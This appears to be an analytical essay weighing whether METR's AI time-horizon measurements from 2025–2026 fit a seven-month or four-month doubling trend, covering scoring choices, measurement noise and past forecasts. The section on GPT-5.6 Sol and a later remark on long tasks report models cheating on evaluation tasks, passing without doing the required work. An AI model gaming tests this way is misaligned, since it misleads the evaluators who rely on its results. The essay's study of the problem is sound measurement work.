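| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (407) | at least 16 | 3.8 / 10.1 | at least +2.1 / +0.7 | at most 3.3 months |

The figure for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that METR measured in February, comes from Lee (2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* puts Opus 4.6 at twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. METR says its intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. For GPT-5.2, that would mean roughly 3 to 12 hours. The slower trend's 2.6 hours is just below that range, while the faster trend's 5.2 hours is well within it.

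METR also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None overtook Opus 4.6 on METR's standard count, so they are weak tests of trends that describe the best models. The slower trend predicts time horizons of 3.1 to 3.4 hours for their release dates, between 5 February and 5 March, and the faster trend predicts 7.1 to 8.4 hours.

In 2025, a later starting point favoured the seven-month trend. Starting from o3, which has a horizon of 121 minutes on TH1.1, still improves that trend's fit, but no longer enough to make it the better one. GPT-5.2's measured horizon of 6 hours is about midway between the 4.4 hours predicted by the seven-month trend and the 7.8 hours predicted by the four-month trend. For Opus 4.6, the predictions are 5.3 and 10.8 hours. Its measured horizon of 12.0 hours is 1.2 doublings above the first and 0.2 above the second, although the seven-month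 prediction now falls almost exactly on the lower end of the measurement's confidence interval. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is at least 1.3 doublings above the seven-month trend and at least level with the four-month trend, which predicts 15 hours.

Counting from o3 is the fairer test of the four-month figure. By that count, the later models of 2025 followed the seven-month trend on the original task suite. The best models of the following winter did not, but METR measured them on the newer suite, where o3 itself scored higher than on the original.

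### Testing the 89-day rate

In January 2026 METR published an even faster rate, a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. The strongest model in that fit was Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, so it is the natural starting point for a second test. Before the March correction, METR estimated its time horizon at 5.3 hours on TH1.1. The correction lowered estimates for recent models by at most a fifth, so 5 hours is a reasonable round figure.

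| Model | Days after Opus 4.5 | Predicted, 89 days | Predicted, 4 months | Predicted, 7 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 134 | 14.2 | 10.7 | 7.7 | at least 16 |

GPT-5.2 is not strictly an out-of-sample test, because OpenAI released it before METR published the rate. But METR had not yet reported a horizon for it, and a 17-day gap is too short to separate the three rates anyway.

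The Opus 4.6 result fits all three rates, because all three predictions lie inside the model's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its estimate is closest to the 89-day prediction, at 0.45 doublings above it. But after 73 days, the 89-day and seven-month predictions differ by only half a doubling, which the measurement is not precise enough to detect. Mythos Preview came later, so the predictions had more time to diverge. The model's lower limit of 16 hours is about twice what the seven-month trend predicts from Opus 4.5, and slightly more than what the 89-day rate predicts.

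Any of the three rates could produce results like these over four months if one or two developers happened to release strong models close together. The projections from Claude 3.7 Sonnet are better evidence for the faster trend because they cover more than a year, so the timing of releases affects them less.

### Why METR stopped giving exact figures

Estimating a model's horizon requires shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours and few that take eight hours or more. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that take at least eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" about a month after its release.

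When a model fails few long tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and small differences in its results change the estimate a lot. For example, a model that succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks, and whose log-odds of success fall by 0.55 with each doubling of task length, has a horizon of about 13 hours. METR resamples the tasks to calculate an interval, and one resample might include more of the long tasks that the model can do. If this raises the success rate at eight hours to 70% and flattens the slope to 0.35, the horizon becomes 43 hours. A resample with a 50% success rate at eight hours gives a horizon of eight hours. The interval therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it.

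The published interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the estimate to 5.5 times the estimate. The long tasks added in TH1.1 had narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but the improvement lasted for only one generation of Anthropic's models. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote of the Opus 4.6 figure, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

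That conclusion is right about acceleration beyond the four-month trend. Opus 4.6's interval extends from below the faster trend's prediction of 7.1 hours to far above it, so its 12-hour estimate cannot show that growth had become faster than one doubling every four months. The weak upper bound is not evidence for the slower trend, though, because that trend's prediction lies below the interval, where TH1.1 has many more tasks and measures better.

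On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR reports the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", so the table gives only a lower limit on the error for Mythos Preview. The true horizon might be 17 hours or 50, but even 17 hours would be above the faster trend when that trend is projected from the 60-minute anchor.

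### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend more on how METR scored cheating than on the length of the tasks. The model cheated in some runs, earning a pass without doing the work the task called for. Before publishing a horizon, METR searches for such runs with automatic tools and by hand, and several human reviewers decide how to score the ones it flags. These decisions make a modest difference for most models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR arrived at 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours under a third scoring method.

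The table shows the errors for the three readings, measured from both anchors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a 1-hour horizon, sixteen months earlier) and Opus 4.5 (a 5-hour horizon, seven months earlier). Each cell again gives the error against the seven-month trend first, then the error against the four-month trend.

| Reading | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet (predicted 4.9 / 16 hours) | From Opus 4.5 (predicted 10 / 17 hours) |
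|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | +1.2 / −0.5 | +0.2 / −0.6 |
| 71 hours | +3.9 / +2.2 | +2.8 / +2.1 |
| more than 270 hours | more than +5.8 / +4.1 | more than +4.8 / +4.0 |

The 11.3-hour reading fits the faster trend better when the projection starts in February 2025 and the slower trend better when it starts in November 2025. It is also slightly below Opus 4.6's horizon, so on this reading OpenAI's new model did not set a record. The other two readings are nearer the faster trend from either starting date, but they are so far above it that they are poor evidence for a four-month doubling time. A horizon of 71 hours would mean horizons had doubled every 2.6 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

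The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress on the faster trend. The two higher estimates are far above 16 hours, and even the longest task in the suite is less than half as long as 71 hours. METR did not consider the June figures robust. Of the three estimates, only 11.3 hours is within the suite's range, and it is based on crediting the model only for tasks it did. If it is too low, that is probably because the model could have succeeded honestly in some of the runs where it cheated.

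### The longer task suite of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements on Time Horizon 2 (TH2), a suite that adds tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some of the added tasks are also more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the measurements as evidence on how far publicly available models could speed up AI research.

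Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised how the field evaluates AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The doubling trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, and both the seven-month and the four-month figures are based on tasks of this kind. The judgement tests therefore limit what a long horizon implies about research work, but they do not change which trend the horizons follow.

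*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It lies between METR's January fits of 131 and 89 days and is close to the four-month figure of July 2025. The rate is almost twice as fast as METR's original headline figure of seven months. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, which makes the new rate look like a continuation of the original trend.

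A fitted rate is weaker evidence than a new model's score, because the fit can include the models that first suggested the four-month trend. GPT-6 Astra can be scored directly. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, 556 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon, the seven-month trend predicts 6.1 hours for that date and the four-month trend predicts 23.5 hours. If Astra's horizon is a 40-hour working week, it is 2.7 doublings above the seven-month trend and 0.8 above the four-month trend, and the implied doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.4 months.

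The seven-month trend is also too slow when extrapolated from a later model. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), an essay by a METR employee, notes that growth at the 2019–2025 pace from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Astra had about twice that horizon almost four months before the end of the year.

#### How wrong the long tasks would have to be

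Astra's score compares a horizon from TH2 with an anchor from TH1.1. It is hard to establish how long people need for very long tasks, because few can be paid to spend weeks on a test problem. Even in TH1.1, METR had to estimate the lengths of most of the longest tasks. If the task lengths in TH2 are overestimates, Astra's horizon would be too long.

The error would have to be large to change the result. The midpoint between the two trends' predictions, measured in doublings, is 12 hours, so the slower trend would be closer only if Astra's actual horizon were less than a third of the reported working week. Halving every long task's estimated length would reduce the horizon to 20 hours, slightly below the faster trend's prediction and 1.7 doublings above the slower trend's.

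*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November, suggests how large such errors might be. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although some averages come from very few people and some tasks have no successful human attempt. Accounting for that uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Assuming a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

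An error of that size would cancel out if it affected all tasks equally, because the 60-minute anchor would change by the same factor. It would matter only if METR had overestimated how long the long tasks take but not the short ones. Astra's horizon would then be 17 hours, still nearer the faster trend. Adding the 35% reduction that some alternative curves produce would bring it to about 11 hours, just on the slower side of the midpoint between the trends. The slower trend would therefore fit Astra better only if both errors were at full size and in the same direction.

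ErnestScribbler found that doubling times varied much less than horizons. For example, counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the slope hardly changed because all of them got longer. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size would put a doubling time of 3.6 months between about 3.2 and 4 months, well below seven.

The re-analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional would need. Correcting them would raise the newest models' horizons most, so the true pace would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. The post is recent, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so its exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern, which agrees with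 METR's 2025 finding that the slope is more reliable than the level.

#### Easier and harder stretches of the scale

Using a constant doubling time assumes that every doubling of the task horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Fithian notes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold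 increases.

This weakens the evidence that first suggested the faster trend. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, depending on the suite, and o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. Most of the growth between them was on the flat stretch, where horizons lengthen easily. A forecaster who knew this in March 2025 would have had good reason to expect growth to slow from its 2024 pace once horizons passed half an hour.

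Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, was already past the flat stretch, so a projection that starts from it excludes the easy doublings. Later models have gone from one hour to 12 hours on TH1.1 and to about 40 on TH2, a range where each doubling seems to require more progress than it did on the flat stretch. Fithian's curve comes from tasks of up to 30 hours, so it cannot show whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate among the multi-week tasks in TH2. If the curve flattens again there, part of the newest models' lead over the faster trend comes from the time-horizon scale and not from the pace of improvement.

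## How the choice of models and measure changes the verdict

The 2026 results favour the four-month trend, but a scorer who has already seen them can choose models, dates and a starting point that favour the seven-month trend. If both trends start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading models released since March 2025 are closer to the four-month trend, whether the scorer counts all of them, only those that set records, or only one developer's. If both trends start from o3, released seven weeks later, most of these selections are closer to the seven-month trend. Using an 80% success threshold instead of 50% also favours the seven-month trend, at least until Claude Mythos Preview.

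### The choices open to a scorer

Both trends describe the best models, so a scorer might count only those that set a record. METR (2026) reasoned similarly when it left weaker models out of its re-measurement for TH1.1 because they were unlikely to change the trend. A scorer might instead count every leading model, because this gives more measurements and lets the scorer decide what counts without looking at the results.

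A scorer can also track a single company's models. These tend to share training methods and tools, so comparing them removes some differences unrelated to time, but neither trend was about a single company.

The date assigned to a model can change the verdict. METR plots models by release date, but OpenAI had shown a model called o3 in December 2024, four months before it released o3, and a model dated to December cannot test a claim made in March. One forum commenter considered what would have happened if METR had tested o3 in December. The horizon would have risen from about 40 minutes for o1 to 1.5 hours in 98 days. Continued growth at that rate implies a horizon of 4.6 hours by early May 2025, and no known model came close. Dating o3 to December would therefore have made the whole field look behind schedule, even though o3 seemed ahead of schedule in April. The example is imperfect because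 the December model seems to have differed from the one METR tested.

If models were dated by when METR published their results, the trend would include METR's delays. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its tracker on the day of release but took 55 days to add GPT-5.2. Using the later date moves GPT-5.2 from 0.2 doublings above the four-month trend to 0.2 doublings below it.

First published estimates have the advantage that nobody can adjust them after seeing how the test is going, but revised estimates correct mistakes, such as the one that put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours instead of 12.0.

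The table applies these choices to twelve models: the eight from 2025, then GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is counted as exactly 16 hours. It omits Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which METR also measured. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov gives 390 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex, a figure from before METR's March correction. The latest scores come from TH1 for Grok 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and from TH1.1 for the other eight models. The table compares each score with the starting model's score on the same suite. Each pair of numbers shows the average error, in doublings, against the seven-month trend and then the four-month trend.

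| Models and scores | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearer trend | From o3 | Nearer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, latest scores | +0.9 / +0.1 | 4 months | +0.2 / −0.5 | 7 months |
| Record-setting models, latest scores | +1.1 / +0.2 | 4 months | +0.5 / −0.3 | 4 months |
| All twelve, first scores | +0.8 / 0.0 | 4 months | +0.3 / −0.4 | 7 months |
| Anthropic only, latest scores | +0.9 / +0.1 | 4 months | +0.3 / −0.4 | 7 months |
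| OpenAI only, latest scores | +0.9 / +0.1 | 4 months | +0.2 / −0.5 | 7 months |

The starting point affects the verdict more than anything else in the table, as it did for the 2025 models alone. The verdicts that start from o3 could easily change. In the top row, the seven-month trend would no longer fit better if o3's true horizon was 111 minutes instead of 121, which is within METR's interval of 74 to 201 minutes. The verdict that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would reverse if that model's horizon was 82 minutes instead of 60.

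Adding GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours and GPT-6 Astra at 40 hours would bring two of the results from o3, the one for OpenAI models only and the one using first scores, to a near tie. It would not change any of the other results.

When the projection starts from o3, the verdict depends on whether it is compared with all later models or only those that set records. o3 held the record, so comparing it with models that never did, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, makes growth look slower than it was at the frontier. An average over all leading models is a reasonable way to describe a typical major release, but neither trend predicts how good a typical release will be.

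Following one developer can be similarly misleading, because companies overtake one another. Anthropic's task horizon rose from 101 minutes with Opus 4 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.0 months. OpenAI's rose from 121 minutes with o3 to 390 minutes with GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, doubling every 5.7 months. Anthropic started behind and finished ahead, so its rate includes catching up. OpenAI's rate depends on where the series stops. If it extends to GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours on TH2, the doubling time since o3 falls to 3.9 months.

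### Why record scores tend to be too high

A record score probably includes some good luck, so scoring only record-setters tends to overstate task horizons. If four models were equally good and the luck in each score had a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, the highest score would on average be about one standard deviation, or 0.3 doublings, too high. With eight such models, it would be about 0.4 doublings too high. An inflated record also hides later progress, because a slightly better model with average luck would not set a new record.

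This bias affects the growth rate only if it changes over time, because the starting model was also a record-setter. The bias probably grew between 2025 and 2026 because METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. If the standard deviation of the measurement error rose from 0.3 to 0.6 doublings, the best of four scores would be 0.6 doublings too high instead of 0.3, and the extra 0.3 would look like progress.

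That bias is too small to make the seven-month trend fit as well as the four-month trend. If both trends start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 would have to be 1.35 doublings too high, or about 2.5 times the true value, for them to fit equally well. If they start from o3, it would have to be about 0.7 doublings too high, and the bias could account for nearly half of that.

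A scorer can avoid most of the problem by choosing models without using their horizons, for example by taking each developer's most capable public model. This keeps the focus on the frontier without favoring models whose horizons were measured too high by chance.

### Reading a pace from two models

The late 2025 results could support very different rates, depending on which models were compared. METR's first published horizons were 92 minutes for o3 and 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released 217 days later, which implies a doubling every 8.7 months. One forum commenter extrapolated from the models in that span and expected an 8-hour horizon in September 2026. The commenter suggested that Opus 4.5, which METR had just put at nearly five hours, might be an outlier. METR's February 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6 exceeded 8 hours.

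The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 gives the opposite impression. The horizon rose from 137 to 289 minutes in 109 days, a doubling every 3.3 months. Both calculations use METR's figures correctly, and the later models in each pair came out five days apart.

Even a fit through more points can depend on its start date. In February 2026, akimakimov listed doubling times of 183 days (about six months) for all of METR's models since 2019, 123 days since 2023, 100 days for record-setting models since 2024, and 45.5 days (about a month and a half) for the last six months. The shortest relies heavily on the first, uncorrected estimate for Opus 4.6.

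A METR researcher had already answered this kind of argument in 2025, when a commenter cited the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 as evidence of fourfold growth every seven months. The researcher replied that two points are too few to extrapolate from, because chance can easily move one model by a couple of months or a factor of two. A model might happen to suit METR's tasks or work badly with its testing software. A company barely at the frontier might also release a slightly better model just before the leader releases a much better one, which is roughly what happened in November 2025.

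A doubling time estimated from two measurements is noisy. If horizons truly double every four months, they grow by 0.89 doublings in 109 days. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, the difference between two has a standard deviation of 0.42. An error of one standard deviation would make the doubling time look like 7.6 months if it reduced the measured growth, or 2.7 months if it increased it. The commenter who had relied on o3 later partly withdrew the argument after noticing that o3 is almost on trend when GPT-2 and GPT-3 are left out of the fit.

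### When a test becomes data

The published trend also changes as new models arrive. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* recounts that METR added o3 and o4-mini to its graph, which then showed faster progress than METR had reported in March. In April 2025, o3 was a test of the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, but the revised version includes o3 in its data.

Refitting the trend line is the right way to describe the past, but it makes the trend harder to prove wrong. A model that beats the trend shifts the refitted line towards itself, so it misses the new line by less. The effect is small with one model among twelve, but it accumulates over several updates. The estimated doubling time for models since 2019 fell from 212 days in March 2025 to 196 in January 2026 and 183 in February.

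The February fit to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 123 days, almost exactly four months. This is weak evidence on whether Opus 4.6 followed a four-month trend, because the fit includes Opus 4.6. The fit also predates METR's correction of that model's horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time in METR's fit since the correction as 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158.

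### Models METR did not measure

METR warns readers not to treat its record as a complete list of the most capable models. It has limited staff and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. It sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes a result once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in.

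An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Researchers first adapt the testing program to the new model on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in total, and check for cheating and for runs that had too little computing budget. They often have to redo parts of this because tasks are broken or METR's systems fail.

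METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its tracker page as recent models without a horizon, and Metavert still listed all three as missing in October 2026. Their results are unlikely to reverse the verdict when the trends start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For a model released in late April 2026, the seven-month trend predicts a horizon of 4 hours and the four-month trend predicts 11.5 hours, so a model would fit the seven-month trend better only if its horizon were under about 7 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. A weaker model could still lower an average over all releases, but it could not lower the longest horizon reached so far.

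METR's publication rule might exclude some strong models, because METR has the most trouble defending an estimate when a model solves nearly all the tasks or cheats on many of them. The rule does not favour high or low scores as such.

The lack of data on unreleased models is a larger gap. Companies use their best systems internally before the public sees them, so a trend in public models shows when companies released new capabilities, not when they first had them. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues from Anthropic's own capability index that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, but the internal models do not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same chart with only public models, only Opus models and only the largest model family of each period, and found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper slope also fits well.

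### The 80% horizon

An 80% horizon requires a model to be more reliable than a 50% horizon does. Both trends were first fitted to 50% horizons, but METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so the same two rates can be tested against 80% horizons.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdko listed its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 32 minutes in November. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 then set a 50% record of 4 hours 49 minutes, but had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR initially put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 63 minutes, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's at about 4 hours.

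The table starts both trends from o3's 20 minutes. Horizons are in minutes, and each pair again puts the seven-month trend first.

| Model | Days after o3 | Measured 80% horizon | Predicted | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113 | 25 | 29 / 38 | −0.2 / −0.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 217 | 32 | 41 / 69 | −0.3 / −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 27 | 41 / 71 | −0.6 / −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 295 | 63 | 52 / 107 | +0.3 / −0.8 |
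| Claude Mythos Preview | 356 | about 240 | 64 / 151 | +1.9 / +0.7 |

The four models up to February 2026 are all nearer the seven-month trend, and three of them are below it. On average, the five models are 0.2 doublings above the seven-month trend and 0.6 below the four-month trend. Their 50% horizons, also counted from o3, average 0.6 doublings above the seven-month trend and 0.2 below the four-month trend, so changing only the success threshold reverses the verdict.

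Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is nearer the four-month trend than the seven-month trend, even at 3 hours instead of 4. The 80% horizon doubled about every 17 months from o3 to Opus 4.5, but every 3.3 months from o3 to Mythos Preview. The 3.3-month figure is based on scores from two suites, since METR measured o3's 20-minute horizon on TH1 and Mythos Preview's on TH1.1. It also depends on one model, and METR gave no 80% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol to check it against.

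The flat stretch in late 2025 occurred because the success curve became less steep. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% and 80% horizons, 162 and 32 minutes, are 2.3 doublings apart. The log-odds of success differ by 1.39 between those two points, so they fell by about 0.6 with each doubling of task length. For Opus 4.5 the two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, and the log-odds fell by only 0.4 per doubling. Opus 4.5 did better on long tasks, but its success rate declined so gradually that it crossed 80% at a shorter task length than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's did.

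METR's remark that the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends holds for the whole series, where six years of growth outweigh any difference between them, but not for the period used to test the seven-month and four-month trends. The 50% horizon had usually been four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, but by METR's first estimates it was 11 times as long for Opus 4.5 and 14 times as long for Opus 4.6.

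#### Whether 50% is too low a bar

Mythos Preview's result in May 2026 led some commentators to say that it had broken METR's graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate, a bar he considers arbitrary and low. The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and more at 95%. He sees reliability as the main problem with generative AI, which a graph based on 50% success does not address.

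METR argues against a much stricter success threshold on practical grounds. To measure a horizon at 99%, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and to time people on. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails about once in a set of 100 tasks, so one broken task would double its failures.

At its 50% horizon, a model is also more reliable on some tasks than on others. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. A user who knows which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those, even though its overall success rate is close to 50%.

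Marcus is right that the 50% horizon cannot show whether a model is ready to work without supervision. It is better suited to comparing growth rates, because a few failures on easy tasks affect the curve less at that point. But METR's practical argument is much weaker against 80% than against 99%, since METR already reports 80% horizons. By 2026 the 80% horizon was also easier to measure, because at 4 hours it was well inside TH1.1's range, while the 50% horizon, at 16 hours, was at the edge. The 80% horizon also depends less on the longest tasks, where cheating is a problem. According to Metavert, METR found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

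### A test fixed in advance

Most of these disagreements disappear if the scorer settles the rules before seeing any results. A fair test of the two trends could use the following:

1. Write down both doubling times and one starting point, and keep them when METR refits its line. If the starting point is a single model, repeat the test from a second one named in advance.
2. Score each developer's most capable public model, dated by its public release. List the models that METR skips as missing.
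3. Use the same task suite for the starting model and the new ones. Decide beforehand how to count runs in which a model cheats, and report both the first estimate and any correction.
4. Report the 50% and 80% horizons together. Above the suite's ceiling, treat the 50% figure as a lower limit.
5. Do not give a verdict on a single model until the two predictions are at least two doublings apart, which takes about 19 months. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, a model exactly on one trend would then need an error of more than two standard deviations to look closer to the other.

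## Forecasts recorded before the results were known

Several people made numerical forecasts of METR's future time horizons before the results were known, and most of them missed. Forecasts from the first half of 2025 were mostly too high. Those from August 2025 to January 2026 were too low, and the best-known upward revision, from March 2026, looks too high so far. Most forecasters assumed a pace between the seven-month and four-month trends or close to the four-month one, and none simply extended the seven-month trend.

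### What a dated forecast adds

Anyone scoring a trend line can choose the starting point and the set of models, and those choices can reverse the conclusion. In a good forecast, they are fixed in advance. For example, a forecast of the longest 50% horizon that METR will have reported by 31 December 2026 can be scored without choosing a starting point or averaging over releases, and nobody can refit it when a new model arrives.

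A probability range also shows how surprising a result is. The seven-month trend, extended from Claude Opus 4.5, gives about 18 hours for the end of 2026, but readers can't judge from that figure alone whether 30 hours would be a small miss or would refute the trend. A forecaster who puts the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40 hours expects a result above 40 hours one time in five. Over many such forecasts, about 60% of the results should fall inside the range.

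An accurate forecast does not confirm a trend, because forecasters combine the trend with their own judgement. Forecasts about the same few models also tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent tests.

### AI 2027 and its curve

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expected faster growth than either trend. Its chart showed the 80% horizon doubling in less and less time. In tdko's thread on GPT-5, which had just scored 25 minutes, one commenter read the curve as reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 32 minutes that November, 2.9 doublings short of 4 hours.

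The forecast seemed accurate at first. Astral Codex Ten's April 2025 blog post *AI Futures* noted that the group had argued for a faster pace only days before METR published its results for o3 and o4-mini, which matched the faster trend. The timing made it a real prediction, but a very easy one to get right, because the seven-month and four-month trends had barely diverged when o3 came out.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, replied to the GPT-5 criticism in the same thread. He agreed that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario, and said his own median forecast was already later than 2027 when the scenario was published. He said the curve was a simplified version of the group's forecasting model, but thought it reasonable to judge the group by it. GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original forecasting model's central path among those that reached a superhuman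 coder in 2027. After the group fixed an error in how the forecasting model handled AI speeding up AI research, that path fitted past AI models much better and GPT-5 slightly worse.

His defence shows why a published curve is a poor substitute for a range. The model produced many paths, and the group chose some of them because they reached a certain milestone by a certain date. A result can therefore be far from the published curve but close to another path the model produced.

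AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later put the real pace of progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and estimated that if this continued, AI would automate coding in 2028. The 80% horizon gives a similar figure. Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in April 2026, roughly three months after the scenario's curve did. Progress that took nine months in the scenario had taken a little over twelve in reality, about 74% of the scenario's pace. This comparison relies on one model and on a newer task suite than the one behind the curve.

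Cole Wyeth, another participant in the thread, forecast the opposite, that models would fall behind even the seven-month trend before they could do tasks of 8 to 16 hours. He came closest to being right in November 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 0.14 doublings below that trend, counted from o3. Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour time horizon, were well above it.

### Greenblatt's forecasts

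Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecast GPT-5's horizon in July 2025, a few weeks before its release. Extending the four-month trend from o3 gave 3 hours, and he subtracted 15 minutes because he expected GPT-5 to fall slightly below the trend. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, 0.3 doublings below his forecast of 2 hours 45 minutes. A commenter in tdko's thread noted that GPT-5 could have reached 2 hours 41 minutes without spurious failures, which is 4 minutes below the forecast.

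GPT-5's original score was below Greenblatt's forecast, but on TH1.1, the suite METR adopted in January 2026, its horizon is 214 minutes, which is 0.4 doublings above the forecast. The original score is the fair comparison, since Greenblatt was predicting a result on the suite METR then used. But the new score makes a four-month doubling time look slightly too slow, rather than slightly too fast as the original score did.

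In his August post, Redwood Research's Greenblatt wrote that he had earlier seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 doublings short of that. He described this scenario only afterwards and gave no probability, so it is weaker evidence than the GPT-5 forecast, but it shows what the optimists of early 2025 thought possible.

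Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. The 135-day figure matches the growth from o1, which had a task horizon of 39 minutes in early December 2024, to GPT-5. Much of that growth came with o3, however, and the doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 was 197 days. Greenblatt noticed this and wrote that the data were consistent with a single jump at o3 followed by growth closer to the historical pace.

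He therefore hedged, predicting a doubling time of around 170 days (5.6 months) for the next two years. At that rate, the horizon would reach 40 hours in mid-July 2027 and 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra, which Faisal puts at about 40 hours, came out in September 2026, ten months ahead of that forecast. Part of the gap is due to the newer suites. Starting from GPT-5's longer horizon on TH1.1, the same rate reaches 40 hours in March 2027, still more than six months after Astra's release.

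Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, as well as the time horizon. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated about two times in its investigation at Anthropic.

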